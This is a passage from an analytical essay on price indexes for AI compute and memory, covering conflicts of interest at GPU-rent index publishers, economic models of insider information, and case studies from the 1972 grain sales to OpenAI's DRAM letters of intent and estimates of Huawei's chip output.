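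Most new dollar contracts now use the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since 2018. It measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds, and over a trillion dollars is lent this way each day. The New York Fed sorts the loans by interest rate and takes the rate at the midpoint of the total dollars lent (the volume-weighted median). It also publishes the total volume and the spread of rates, so users can see when the market is thin or unusual. The data come from a bank and a clearing house that process the loans, so borrowers and lenders can't skew the rate by submitting self-serving estimates.

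When regulators replaced LIBOR with SOFR, they gave up on measuring what banks pay for longer, unsecured loans and chose a rate with much better data. Publishers of compute indexes may face a similar choice. Training companies might prefer an index of one-year contracts for large clusters, but if those contracts are few and private, an index of ordinary eight-chip servers would be more trustworthy.

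### Who owns the index

The trading firm DRW has invested in Silicon Data. DRW's founder, Don Wilson, also co-founded Compute Exchange, the sister company that supplies some of the data. Carmen Li runs both Silicon Data and Compute Exchange. A trading firm could profit from compute futures if it learned about changes to the index early, influenced the method, or arranged rentals that were included in the index. There is no evidence that DRW or anyone else has done this, but users would have trouble detecting it because they can't see the underlying rentals.

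According to Kutler, Wilson argues that the indexes are "robust, well-constructed and not readily susceptible to manipulation" because they draw on numerous neoclouds as well as Compute Exchange, and don't depend on a few hyperscalers' prices. The last five words of the quotation echo the legal test that a futures contract has to meet.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for financial-market regulators, has published standards that help in judging this defence. Its 2012 principles cover oil price reporting agencies, which survey traders and publish prices. Its 2013 principles, written after the LIBOR scandal, cover financial benchmarks in general. The principles aren't laws, but regulators and exchanges often assess prices and benchmarks against them.

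IOSCO wants a benchmark to be based on genuine transactions between independent parties wherever possible, in preference to firm offers or expert judgement. Having many contributors helps, but Wilson's word "numerous" doesn't show how much each one counts. If an index had 30 contributors and one had a weight of 40%, that contributor could move the average by $0.10 by raising its price $0.25, twice as far as in the five-provider example. Silicon Data could address this concern by publishing the largest contributor's weight without naming the company. In its principles, IOSCO already asks publishers to explain each price, including the number and volume of transactions behind it and how much judgement they used.

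Leaving out the hyperscalers prevents Amazon or Microsoft from moving the index by changing a posted price. But hyperscalers own most AI compute, so rents at neoclouds may not be typical of the market. IOSCO asks that a benchmark accurately represent what it claims to measure. Silicon Data's indexes could meet that standard as measures of on-demand rents at neoclouds, but probably not if either were presented as "the price of compute".

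The ownership question is harder. IOSCO expects publishers to identify, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, including their owners', and to keep staff who set prices separate from staff with other business interests. Disclosure has been fairly good. CME disclosed in its announcement that DRW backs Silicon Data, and Wilson mentioned the sister company's role. Separation is more difficult when one person runs both the index publisher and a marketplace that feeds it data. An oversight committee with independent members could help, particularly if it had to approve every change of method. Wilson's argument about the number of neoclouds doesn't address this problem, since a well-diversified index can still have a publisher with a conflict of interest.

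DRW isn't the only investor with a possible stake in the index. Silicon Data announced $30.5 million of new funding on August 11, the same day CME set its launch date. The investors included CME's venture arm, the trading firms Jump and Wintermute, and Samsung's venture arm. Higher chip rental prices would probably help Samsung's memory business. CME earns fees when people trade its contracts but also has a legal duty to prevent their manipulation. Ornn has a conflict too, because it runs a GPU marketplace as well as an index.

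Such ties are common in finance. CME, which lists futures on the S&P 500, has long owned part of the index's publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices. But the 500 companies' share prices are public, so anyone could recompute the index in minutes. With GPU rents, outsiders have to trust the publisher. By the definition of independence given earlier, neither Silicon Data nor Ornn is fully independent, because companies or people with a stake in the price may be able to influence it.

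Competition between indexes would help a little. If Silicon Data's H100 price rose by 5% while Ornn's didn't move, traders would ask why. But some of the same neoclouds may supply price data to both, and a gap could also reflect the difference between on-demand prices and completed deals. The comparison would be much more useful if both firms published an extra index for the same unit, such as an eight-chip H100 server in the United States, rented for a month.

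A public office could do even better with the legal power to collect rental prices. No law requires companies to report what they charge for compute, as a critic quoted by Kutler points out. Large meatpackers did not have to report cattle prices either, until Congress required it. A similar law could require cloud companies above a certain size to report the chip, location, length and price of each new rental. The office could then publish a weekly volume-weighted median price for the most common chips, along with the volume and the spread of prices.

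Such a law would cover the long private contracts that the CFTC worries about, including those of the hyperscalers. A company could still arrange a sham rental with a friendly customer, but it would have to file a false report with the government, and one deal among thousands would have little effect on the price. Companies would object that competitors might work out their prices, so the office would need the same kind of disclosure control as for cattle. It would also have to decide how to treat deals that are more than rentals, such as when a cloud company invests in an AI laboratory that promises to spend the money on the cloud company's chips. Those contracts can be enormous, and the stated rent may be very different from the real one, so the office should probably publish them separately.

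## How a dominant buyer or data owner distorts a market

Until such a law exists, the companies with the largest private contracts will know things about the price of compute that nobody else does. They can trade on that knowledge or sell it. A company can also move a market without doing either, if it is the source of the one figure everybody watches. Economists have a model for each of these three cases, and each model leads to a different conclusion about who loses and how much public data would help.

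### Trading on private knowledge

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with three kinds of participant. An insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers set the price and take the other side of every trade. They see only the sum of all orders, so they can't tell the insider's order from the noise traders' orders.

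In the simplest version, everyone trades once. The asset's value $v$ varies around the starting price $p_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and the noise traders' total order $u$ varies around zero with standard deviation $\sigma_u$. The insider's best order $x$ and the resulting price $p$ are

$$x = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}(v - p_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = p_0 + \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}(x + u)$$

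The insider limits the order somewhat, because a bigger one would push the price further towards the true value. The insider's expected profit is $\frac{1}{2}\sigma_v\sigma_u$, where $\sigma_v$ is the uncertainty about the value and $\sigma_u$ is the usual volume of noise trading.

Suppose a future on GPU rents trades at $2.30 per GPU-hour, $\sigma_v$ is $0.20 and $\sigma_u$ is 5 million GPU-hours, so an insider can expect to make $500,000. If a cloud company learns from its own contracts that the index will settle at $2.60, its best order is to buy 7.5 million GPU-hours. This raises the price to $2.45 on average, halfway to the true value, and earns the company $1.125 million. The market makers break even over time, so the insider's profit comes from the noise traders, who might be start-ups hedging their rent.

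In Kyle's model with many rounds of trading, the insider spread its orders out, and by the end the price reflected everything the insider knew. Other traders eventually get the information, but they lose money to the insider in the process.

The formula also gives a rough value for public data. If an official statistic cut the uncertainty from $0.20 to $0.10, the insider's expected profit would halve to $250,000, and an order of any given size would move the price half as much. Attracting twice as much noise trading would instead double the insider's profit and leave the price no more accurate.

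Kyle's model probably understates the advantage of a dominant buyer. Such a buyer can change the value that Kyle's insider only observes, because its own purchases may cause the shortage. It also usually wants the goods themselves, so it gains mainly by buying them before the price rises.

### Selling the knowledge

A company that owns valuable data can sell it instead of trading on it. *A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) studies a seller with no competitors. The more people trade on the information this seller provides, the more market prices reflect it, and the less anyone will pay for it.

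Kyle's model can show how large the problem is. If $n$ traders all know the true value, their combined expected profit is

$$\sigma_v \sigma_u \frac{\sqrt{n}}{n+1}$$

In the GPU example this comes to $500,000 for one trader, a combined $300,000 for nine and a combined $99,000 or so for a hundred. Customers won't pay more for the data than they expect to earn from it, so a seller with a hundred customers could collect at most about $99,000 in total.

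The seller could collect more by making the data worse. If it adds a different random error to each customer's copy, the customers trade more cautiously, the price reflects less of what they know, and they compete away less of the profit. With errors of roughly the most profitable size, the hundred customers can expect to make about $355,000 in total. Those errors are unrealistically large, about seven times the original uncertainty, but the seller does have an incentive to degrade the data.

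Selling to one customer exclusively would still earn the seller more, $500,000, because these calculations ignore risk. If customers dislike risk, they won't bet so heavily on one figure, and the seller may earn the most by selling to everyone and adding a different error to each customer's figure.

Other sellers have good reason to be accurate. Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi found in *Information Sale and Competition* that a monopolist selling data should offer every customer its best data when the customers' actions are "strategic complements", meaning that each wants to do more of something when the others do. Companies that compete on price are an example, since a price rise is safer if rivals raise theirs too. Agri Stats's audited, detailed reports for rival meat processors fit this result uncomfortably well.

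There is no evidence that any firm selling data on AI chips adds random errors. Errors that differ between customers would be hard to discover, though, because customers would have to compare their copies, and a subscription contract may forbid that. It is much more common to give subscribers detailed figures immediately and the public rounded or older ones. This is legal, and it also delays the information's effect on the price.

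### Everyone relying on one figure

A published figure can do harm even if it is free and its publisher is honest. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of people who each choose an action, such as how much memory to order. Each person wants their action to match the true state of the market but also to be close to what everyone else does. They put a weight $r$, between 0 and 1, on matching the others.

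Everyone sees the same public estimate $y$, and each person $i$ also has a private estimate $x_i$. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public estimate has precision $\alpha$ and each private one has precision $\beta$, everyone's best choice is

$$a_i = w\,y + (1 - w)\,x_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - r)\beta}$$

When $r$ is zero, people don't care about matching each other, and they weight each estimate in proportion to its precision. As $r$ rises, they put more weight on the public estimate, because it's also the best guide to what other people will do. A buyer who privately doubts the public figure can still reasonably give it this extra weight, knowing that everybody else has seen it.

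Suppose memory prices are about to rise by 50%, but the leading public forecast is 10%. Private estimates are as precise as the forecast, and their errors are independent. If $r$ is zero, buyers give the forecast half the weight, and the average buyer plans for a 30% rise. If $r$ is 0.75, they give it 80% of the weight, and the average buyer plans for 18%. The private errors cancel out across many buyers, but the forecast's error remains because it affects every buyer's plans.

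Buyers in a shortage do have reason to match what others do, since those who order late may get nothing. Memory makers deciding whether to build a factory have much less reason to, because each would prefer to expand when its rivals don't. Morris and Shin show that people in that position rely too much on their private information instead.

The surprising result is that a more precise public figure can make everyone worse off, because people lean on it more heavily than its precision deserves. Svensson's *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), a comment on the paper, showed how special the conditions for this are. More precision does harm only if

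$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} < (2r - 1)(1 - r)$$

The right-hand side is never more than 1/8, which it reaches when $r$ is 0.75. The table shows what happens at that value.

| Precision of the public figure, relative to a private one | Weight people give it | Average squared error (1 = no public figure) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.22 |

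Making a public figure more precise would do harm only if its typical error were nearly three times as large as a private person's. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private forecaster. It also seems unlikely for a statistics office that collects returns from every large chip maker. It's much more plausible for a newspaper headline, which may reach everyone even though people in the industry have more accurate information.

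Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply but made two further points. First, a published figure is better than none only if $\alpha/\beta$ is above $2r - 1$, a threshold that gets close to 1 when people care about little except matching each other. Second, and more important for data on compute, the original model assumes that private errors are independent of each other and of the published figure's error, which isn't true if everyone has read the same analyst.

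In the reply's example, two people's private estimates share part of their error. A central bank has two indicators, one of which also contains that shared error. If the indicators are equally noisy, averaging them halves the variance of the published figure. Yet when $r$ is 0.5, people's average squared error is 0.389 if the bank publishes the average and 0.347 if it publishes only the independent indicator. The less precise figure is more useful because it gives people information they didn't already partly have. Svensson points out that averaging is better when the indicator with the shared error is less noisy. Still, the example gives a public office a good reason to measure compute from invoices or meter readings, even if it could get a slightly more precise total by borrowing from the analysts everybody already reads.

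### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

The best-known example of a large buyer trading on private knowledge is from farming. In the summer of 1972, after a poor harvest, the Soviet state grain agency bought about 12 million tonnes of American wheat, more than a quarter of that year's US crop, along with large amounts of maize and other grain. It negotiated separately and confidentially with several exporters. None of them knew what the others had sold, so only the Soviet buyers knew the total.

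Government policy made the secrecy more profitable. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) was paying exporters a subsidy that kept the export price of wheat at about $1.63 a bushel, whatever happened to the domestic price. By late August the subsidy had reached 47 cents, which means the domestic price had risen to about $2.10. On 440 million bushels, 47 cents a bushel comes to about $207 million. Some farmers, especially in southern states where the harvest comes early, had already sold their wheat at the lower price, which put them in the position of Kyle's noise traders.

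Wheat cost more than $5 a bushel by early 1974. The Soviet purchases contributed to the price, but harvests had also failed in other countries and the dollar had lost value. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the first losses either, because the subsidy rose automatically with the domestic price and would have been expensive even if everyone had known about the sales.

Congress responded in 1973 by making export sales reporting compulsory. Exporters of the main crops must tell USDA each week how much they sold and to which country. The reporting week ends on a Thursday, and USDA publishes the totals the following Thursday, so the public learns of a sale 7 to 13 days after it happens. But an exporter that sells at least 100,000 tonnes of one crop to one destination in a day, or at least 200,000 tonnes in a week, must report it by the next business day, and USDA normally announces it the morning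 after. The thresholds are lower for soybean oil. Anyone who knowingly fails to report risks a fine of up to $25,000 or a year in prison.

These rules would have made the 1972 purchases very difficult to hide. Even if six exporters had each stayed just below 200,000 tonnes a week, the Soviet buyers would have needed ten weeks to get 12 million tonnes of wheat. The ordinary weekly report would have shown the first week's sales, about 1.2 million tonnes, within two weeks. The published figures don't include exporters' names or prices, so they reveal a big buyer's demand while giving rivals little information they could use to coordinate.

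The law leaves gaps, since exporters may list a destination as "unknown" if the buyer hasn't settled on one, and a buyer can still get grain from other countries without telling the US government. But the law sensibly puts the duty to report on sellers, because the United States couldn't have compelled the Soviet Union to report anything.

### China's iron ore buyer

A buyer can have so much market power that publishing its orders isn't enough. China buys roughly three-quarters of the iron ore shipped by sea. In 2022 its government set up China Mineral Resources Group (CMRG) to negotiate on behalf of the country's steel mills. CMRG can see many mills' stocks and plans at once, while a mining company sees mainly its own orders. Sellers are concentrated too, with most of the ore coming from Vale, Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue. Before CMRG, China's mills had long complained that they were bargaining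 separately with these powerful sellers.

Most iron ore contracts use a price index, usually one from the price reporting agency Platts. Platts bases the index on bids, offers and deals in the spot market, where much less ore is traded than the index is used to price. China imports about 1.2 billion tonnes of ore a year, so if all of it followed one index, a change of $1 per tonne would shift about $1.2 billion a year between buyers and sellers.

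Even without manipulation, changing the definition of the standard ore can shift large sums between miners and mills. In January 2026 Platts changed the standard from ore with 62% iron to ore with 61%, because the ore miners typically ship had become poorer. If ore costs $100 a tonne and its price is proportional to its iron content, this change lowers the index by about $1.61. If contracts weren't adjusted for the change, mills would have paid miners almost $2 billion a year less.

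According to press reports in September 2025, CMRG told mills to stop buying Jimblebar fines, a BHP product, and then any new BHP cargoes priced in dollars. In November it reportedly told them to stop buying a second product. The dispute, which continued into 2026, was partly about which index and currency contracts should use. Chinese steelmakers argue that the Platts index relies on too few trades and have promoted indexes compiled in China.

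The complaint about thin trading is reasonable, but a boycott by the largest buyer makes trading even thinner and removes some of the bids the index relies on. An index influenced by that buyer would be no better for anyone else. Neither the miners nor CMRG should control the index, because the miners gain from higher prices and CMRG from lower ones. An index of GPU rents would have the same conflict of interest if one cloud company rented most of the chips and also backed the index.

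Export sales reporting would help miners only a little, because they already know roughly how much ore China needs. Their problem is that they have few other customers large enough to take the ore if CMRG refuses to buy.

### OpenAI's letters of intent for memory

On October 1, 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of large data centres. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies planned to expand production, targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month. DRAM is ordinary computer memory, and HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips. By the next day, newspapers around the world had reported that OpenAI might take 40% of the world's DRAM.

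The letters were much vaguer than that. SK Group (2025) described its letter as covering HBM, gave OpenAI's demand as "up to" 900,000 wafers a month, and left actual volumes to later talks. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025), a South Korean presidential adviser dated the order to 2029. Reuters' wording could also mean 900,000 wafers for the whole year, or 75,000 a month, though both companies' statements give a monthly rate. Jie's *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (November 2026) described the figure as a production target, not a binding order.

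The figure is also easy to count twice. OpenAI gave 900,000 wafers as the target for both suppliers together, while SK Group cited the same number without mentioning Samsung's share. Adding the two announcements would give 1.8 million wafers, or 80% of the world's output by the usual estimate.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* got the 40% by dividing 900,000 wafers a month by 2.25 million, a forecast of world capacity in 2025 based on data from the research firm TechInsights. Other estimates of capacity give quite different shares. DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift* relayed Korean estimates of 600,000–650,000 wafers a month for Samsung and about 500,000 for SK Hynix. Reuters puts their combined share of the DRAM market at about 70%, which would imply a world total of only about 1.6 million.

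| What 900,000 wafers are compared with | Wafers per month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity in 2024 (TechInsights) | 2.07 million | 43% |
| World capacity in 2025 (TechInsights) | 2.25 million | 40% |
| World capacity implied by the Korean estimates | 1.57–1.64 million | 55–57% |
| Samsung and SK Hynix alone | 1.10–1.15 million | 78–82% |
| World capacity in 2029, with 8.7% growth a year | 3.14 million | 29% |

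The third row is rough because market shares usually refer to revenue. If smaller makers earn less per wafer, the true world total is higher than the row shows. Even so, a gap of about 40% between public estimates is large for a figure as basic as the world's DRAM capacity.

The last row extends the growth that analysts expected in 2025 and is the fairest comparison if the adviser's date was right. Even 29% may overstate what other customers would lose, because the announcement was about expanding production. DIGITIMES quoted a Korean industry source who took the number as OpenAI's outlook for the next five to ten years.

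SK Group noted that 900,000 wafers would be more than double the industry's capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025) relayed an estimate of 160,000 wafers a month for SK Hynix's HBM, and a warning that switching from ordinary memory to HBM on such a scale could raise ordinary memory prices. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore had to consider changing their production plans long before OpenAI owed them any money.

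### What happened to memory prices

Most public figures for DRAM contract prices come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm. A month before the letters, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) predicted that prices would peak in late 2025 and start to fall in early 2026 as new capacity opened. A week before the letters, TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025) forecast a fourth-quarter rise of 8–13%. TrendForce later reported that the actual rise was 45–50%.

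The first quarter of 2026 was worse for buyers. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast price increase for ordinary DRAM from 55–60% to 90–95% and predicted that memory for PCs would at least double in price. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 58–63% in the second quarter. Price growth then slowed, partly because PC and phone makers couldn't afford much more, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported a still lower forecast for the fourth quarter.

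In October 2026, Eastmoney's Chinese news item *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) passed on higher figures for the last three quarters of the year, which TrendForce had taken from other reports.

| Quarter | TrendForce's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23% | 45–50% |
| First quarter 2026 | 55–60%, then 90–95% | – |
| Second quarter 2026 | 58–63% | About 80% |
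| Third quarter 2026 | 13–18% | About 40% |
| Fourth quarter 2026 | 10–15% | About 20% |

If we start with the actual rise in late 2025 and compound the midpoints of the latest forecasts, DRAM would cost about 5.9 times as much at the end of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. With the later figures for 2026, the multiple is about 8.6. The two sets of figures may cover different products, which is hard to check because both reached the public through TrendForce.

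TrendForce's September bulletin illustrates a shared error. A PC maker that believed it and waited for prices to fall would have paid nearly three times as much by the first quarter of 2026. No public record shows how many companies waited. TrendForce had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and its forecast was presumably wrong by mistake.

### Did the letters cause the shortage?

The timing suggests that the letters affected the market. SK Hynix's shares rose 12% after the announcement, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (2025), so investors evidently took the letters seriously. By October 29, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) had raised the forecast for the quarter by ten percentage points. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* argues that the non-binding letters changed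 what manufacturers made and whom they supplied, and notes that Micron closed its consumer memory brand, Crucial, that December.

But the shortage has other causes, some of which predate the letters. In July 2025, TrendForce's *Transition between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* already forecast a 10–15% price rise for the quarter. The big manufacturers were phasing out DDR4, an older type of memory, and moving capacity to HBM and server memory. Customers were stocking up on DDR4 in response. TrendForce attributed its October revision to cloud companies' new data centres and didn't blame OpenAI in particular. By the second quarter of 2026, manufacturers' inventories were at historic lows, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*.

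Spending by cloud companies is probably the biggest cause of higher memory prices, though the published figures exaggerate its effect. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% and then 68% of the total. For every $100 they spent in 2025, that means $93 on memory and $105 on everything else in 2026, then $202 and $95 in 2027. Much of the growth in spending is therefore a result of higher memory prices and can't also be their cause. The forecast also implies that spending on everything else will fall 9% in 2027, which is hard to believe while cloud companies are still building so fast.

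Events in 2026 offer a better test of the letters' importance. The Deep Dive reports that OpenAI and Oracle dropped a planned expansion of their Stargate site in Abilene in March. If expected orders from OpenAI had been holding prices up, prices should then have eased. Instead, prices rose at least another 58% in the next quarter, if either the forecast or the later, higher figure is right. The main cause must be demand from other buyers or from OpenAI's other projects.

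The letters may still have had an effect. TrendForce noted in early 2026 that when cloud companies accept higher prices to secure supply, other buyers have to follow or lose their allocation. Morris and Shin's $r$ is high in that situation, so a dramatic public number can bring orders forward even if most buyers doubt it. The evidence is thin, but the price path is consistent with a modest early push from the letters on top of a shortage that was coming anyway.

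### A claim without a source

No reliable source seems to support the popular claim that OpenAI approached Samsung and SK Hynix separately and that neither knew about the other's deal. If true, this would make the case a close parallel to 1972. OpenAI's announcement describes a meeting that day at the presidential office in Seoul, attended by Sam Altman, the chairmen of Samsung and SK, and South Korea's president. The suppliers may have known little about each other's talks before then, as is usual among competitors, but they knew about both letters once OpenAI announced them together.

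### The position in late 2026

Memory is still scarce. Jie reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027, and that SK Hynix has effectively accounted for its production through 2029, including volumes still under negotiation. SK Hynix's customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply, though some of that demand may be duplicate orders that buyers will later cancel.

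Customers with long contracts are in a much better position than everyone else. In July, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung had signed five-year supply agreements with five large data-centre customers and was close to signing with five more. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters. This presumably refers to the supply left for buyers without such contracts, since total output could hardly fall that much.

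There are also signs that the memory market is turning. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* that some Chinese cloud companies have cut their 2027 orders for server memory, although American companies quickly took the freed supply. TrendForce now expects DRAM price rises to shrink and perhaps stop in the second half of 2027. Buyers who read its September 2025 bulletin may want to check this forecast against another source.

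A reporting rule like the one for grain could require memory makers to report large orders within days, separating firm contracts, options and letters of intent. A public office would publish the totals. In October 2025, those totals would have included 900,000 wafers a month under letters of intent, counted once and dated 2029, with none of that amount under firm contracts.

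## How dependence on one source distorts policy

An official who acts on a bad forecast may set a price or a legal threshold for a whole country, whereas a memory buyer that does so loses its own money. If the official can't check a figure and its owner gains from the decision, the decision will tend to favor the owner, even if the official is honest and nobody has lobbied.

Officials usually know when a source has an interest, but the resulting bias is hard to correct for. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled the problem in 1982. Suppose a company's chip output could be anything from 0 to 1 million, all equally likely, and an informed source wants the government to believe a number 50,000 above the truth. A government that believes the report will overestimate output by 50,000. A government that knows about the bias can't simply subtract 50,000, because the source would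 expect this and add 100,000. In the model, the source can at best convey which of three ranges the number is in: below about 133,000, between that and about 467,000, or above that. If the source wants the government to overestimate by 250,000 or more, its report conveys nothing.

Officials seldom know how biased a source is, so they have to look for warning signs. One is that many documents give the same figure because they all took it from one place. Another is that the figure has no error range, since anyone who has made an estimate carefully has some idea of how wrong it could be. The most serious sign is that the source gains from the decision, which is usually easy to find out.

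### Gas reserves in the 1970s

The Federal Power Commission set the maximum price of natural gas sold across American state lines. Around 1970 the industry warned of a shortage, and the commission relied on estimates of the remaining gas from a trade group, the American Gas Association. Committees made up largely of producers' employees prepared the estimates, and the association kept the figures for individual fields secret. Low reserves were an argument for higher prices, and in 1971 the commission raised the maximum price for gas from southern Louisiana, a major producing area.

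Producers could report a low number without lying, because "proved" reserves include only gas that a company is reasonably certain it can produce profitably at current prices. A cautious engineer therefore reports less than an optimistic one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to investigate in 1971, and two years later its staff told a Senate hearing they had found signs of serious underreporting. The companies fought the FTC's subpoenas until an appeals court largely upheld the subpoenas in 1977, and the FTC never proved a conspiracy. Meanwhile, the Federal Power Commission had government engineers make their own estimate from company records for a sample of fields. Their total was about 10% lower than the association's, so if the engineers were right, the industry had overstated its reserves.

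When Arab countries cut off oil exports to the United States in October 1973, the US government also had incomplete information on oil reserves, consumption and the stocks held outside refineries, according to the Department of Energy's official history. A new Federal Energy Office had to work out during the crisis how to collect data. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, John Conti of the Energy Information Administration (EIA) told Canadian legislators that the government had got most of its figures from oil companies, and that "everybody was skeptical" of them.

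Congress responded with a 1976 law, now in the U.S. Code, that called for an energy information system to let officials compare statistics from different sources. A second law created the EIA in 1977, inside the new Department of Energy. Under the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration* section, the president appoints the EIA's head with the Senate's consent, but must choose somebody with the professional background to run such a system. The head can collect and analyse data and publish technical reports without anyone else's approval. The American Statistical Association's *Energy Information Administration* reports that the EIA designs its own mandatory supply surveys. One of its five original groups existed to validate energy information, according to LegiStorm's *Activities of the Energy Information Administration* (1979).

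In its first survey of gas reserves, the EIA estimated that they were about 207 trillion cubic feet at the end of 1977, less than 1% below the industry association's figure of about 209 trillion. The industry's national total was therefore probably close to the truth by then, but for most of the decade nobody outside the industry could know that. Officials spent years arguing about whether the shortage was real, which left less time to deal with it.

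### Huawei's chip output

US export controls restrict both the AI chips that Nvidia can sell in China and the chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories can buy. Supporters and opponents of the controls both cite estimates of how many AI chips Huawei can make without that equipment.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, as Zafar reported in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Three months later, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) put the number at 805,000. That month, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited unnamed people who expected up to 1 million dies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, used 800,000 chips as a deliberately high assumption.

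| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | At most 200,000 chips | – | A low number suggests that his department's controls work |
| Gulf News' unnamed sources | Up to 1 million dies | 1.6 million dies | Unknown, but Huawei gains if customers expect it to deliver |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 chips | About 300,000 chips | Sells research to investors and the industry |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 chips | 2 million chips | Argues for keeping the controls |

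Some of the disagreement is about units. Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies, so a million dies would make only 500,000 chips. IEEE ComSoc adds that the projections include dies Huawei already had in stock. Its article appears to be the same Bloomberg story that Gulf News carries, so anyone who cites both outlets is relying on the same unnamed people. The Council says its figure of 800,000 is double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis's number is slightly higher, perhaps because SemiAnalysis also counts older single-die chips.

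Later evidence suggests that Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 chips was too low. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025. If it sold 200,000, it earned $37,500 per chip, more than Epoch AI's estimate for an H100, which is a better chip. Counting the chips Huawei kept for its own cloud business would raise the number it made.

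SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 also looks doubtful. The firm expected output to fall because Huawei would run out of high-bandwidth memory, unless smuggling or a Chinese supplier filled the gap. Huawei, however, projects from its orders that revenue will reach $12 billion this year, which would be $40,000 a chip if it sold only 300,000. That implies 60% growth, the same as the planned increase in dies, but the match isn't independent confirmation if both figures come from Huawei.

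Nvidia has the opposite interest from Kessler's department. If Huawei can supply China anyway, the controls cost Nvidia sales without holding China back. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company's share of the Chinese market has since fallen to zero. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China. According to press reports at the time, White House officials believed that Huawei could make a few million chips in 2026, more than ten times Kessler's ceiling for 2025. The official estimate of Huawei's output had thus increased just as policy loosened. The officials may have had new evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether they did, because neither estimate came with a public method.

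The disagreement over Huawei's output doesn't matter for some decisions. Even under the Council's high assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates less than 4% for 2026. Huawei clearly can't replace Nvidia worldwide, but it's much less clear whether it can replace what Nvidia used to sell in China, an estimated 1 million H20s (a weaker chip made for that market) in 2024. Producing 200,000 chips would replace a fifth of those, and 805,000 would replace most of them. Officials should check whether a decision would change between the lowest and highest credible estimates before worrying about which is right.

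### Grid requests for data centres that may never exist

A company that wants to build an American data centre asks a utility for a grid connection, and making a request has been easy. In Texas, companies only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Developers therefore ask several utilities about the same project. Latitude Media describes this as logical for each company and almost standard practice. Muir reports in *'Phantom' data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs* that developers are looking for the cheapest power, and that they leave projects in the queue even after the projects stop being viable.

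If ten developers each want one 500-megawatt site and each asks four utilities for power, they request 20 gigawatts but need only 5. No utility can find the duplicates in its own list. Even if every utility cautiously assumes that half of its projects will fail, their forecasts add up to 10 gigawatts, twice the real demand.

In 2024 Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, told lawmakers that peak demand could nearly double by 2030. State regulators didn't have the tools to judge whether this was realistic, according to Fortune (2025). A second Fortune article found no standard way of vetting large projects anywhere in the country. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) complained of "widely varying standards" among the utilities whose requests go into the demand forecast for PJM, a grid in the eastern United States. The office represents electricity customers, so it has an interest in lower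 forecasts, but the growth forecast for PJM was nearly as large as all the demand that ERCOT serves.

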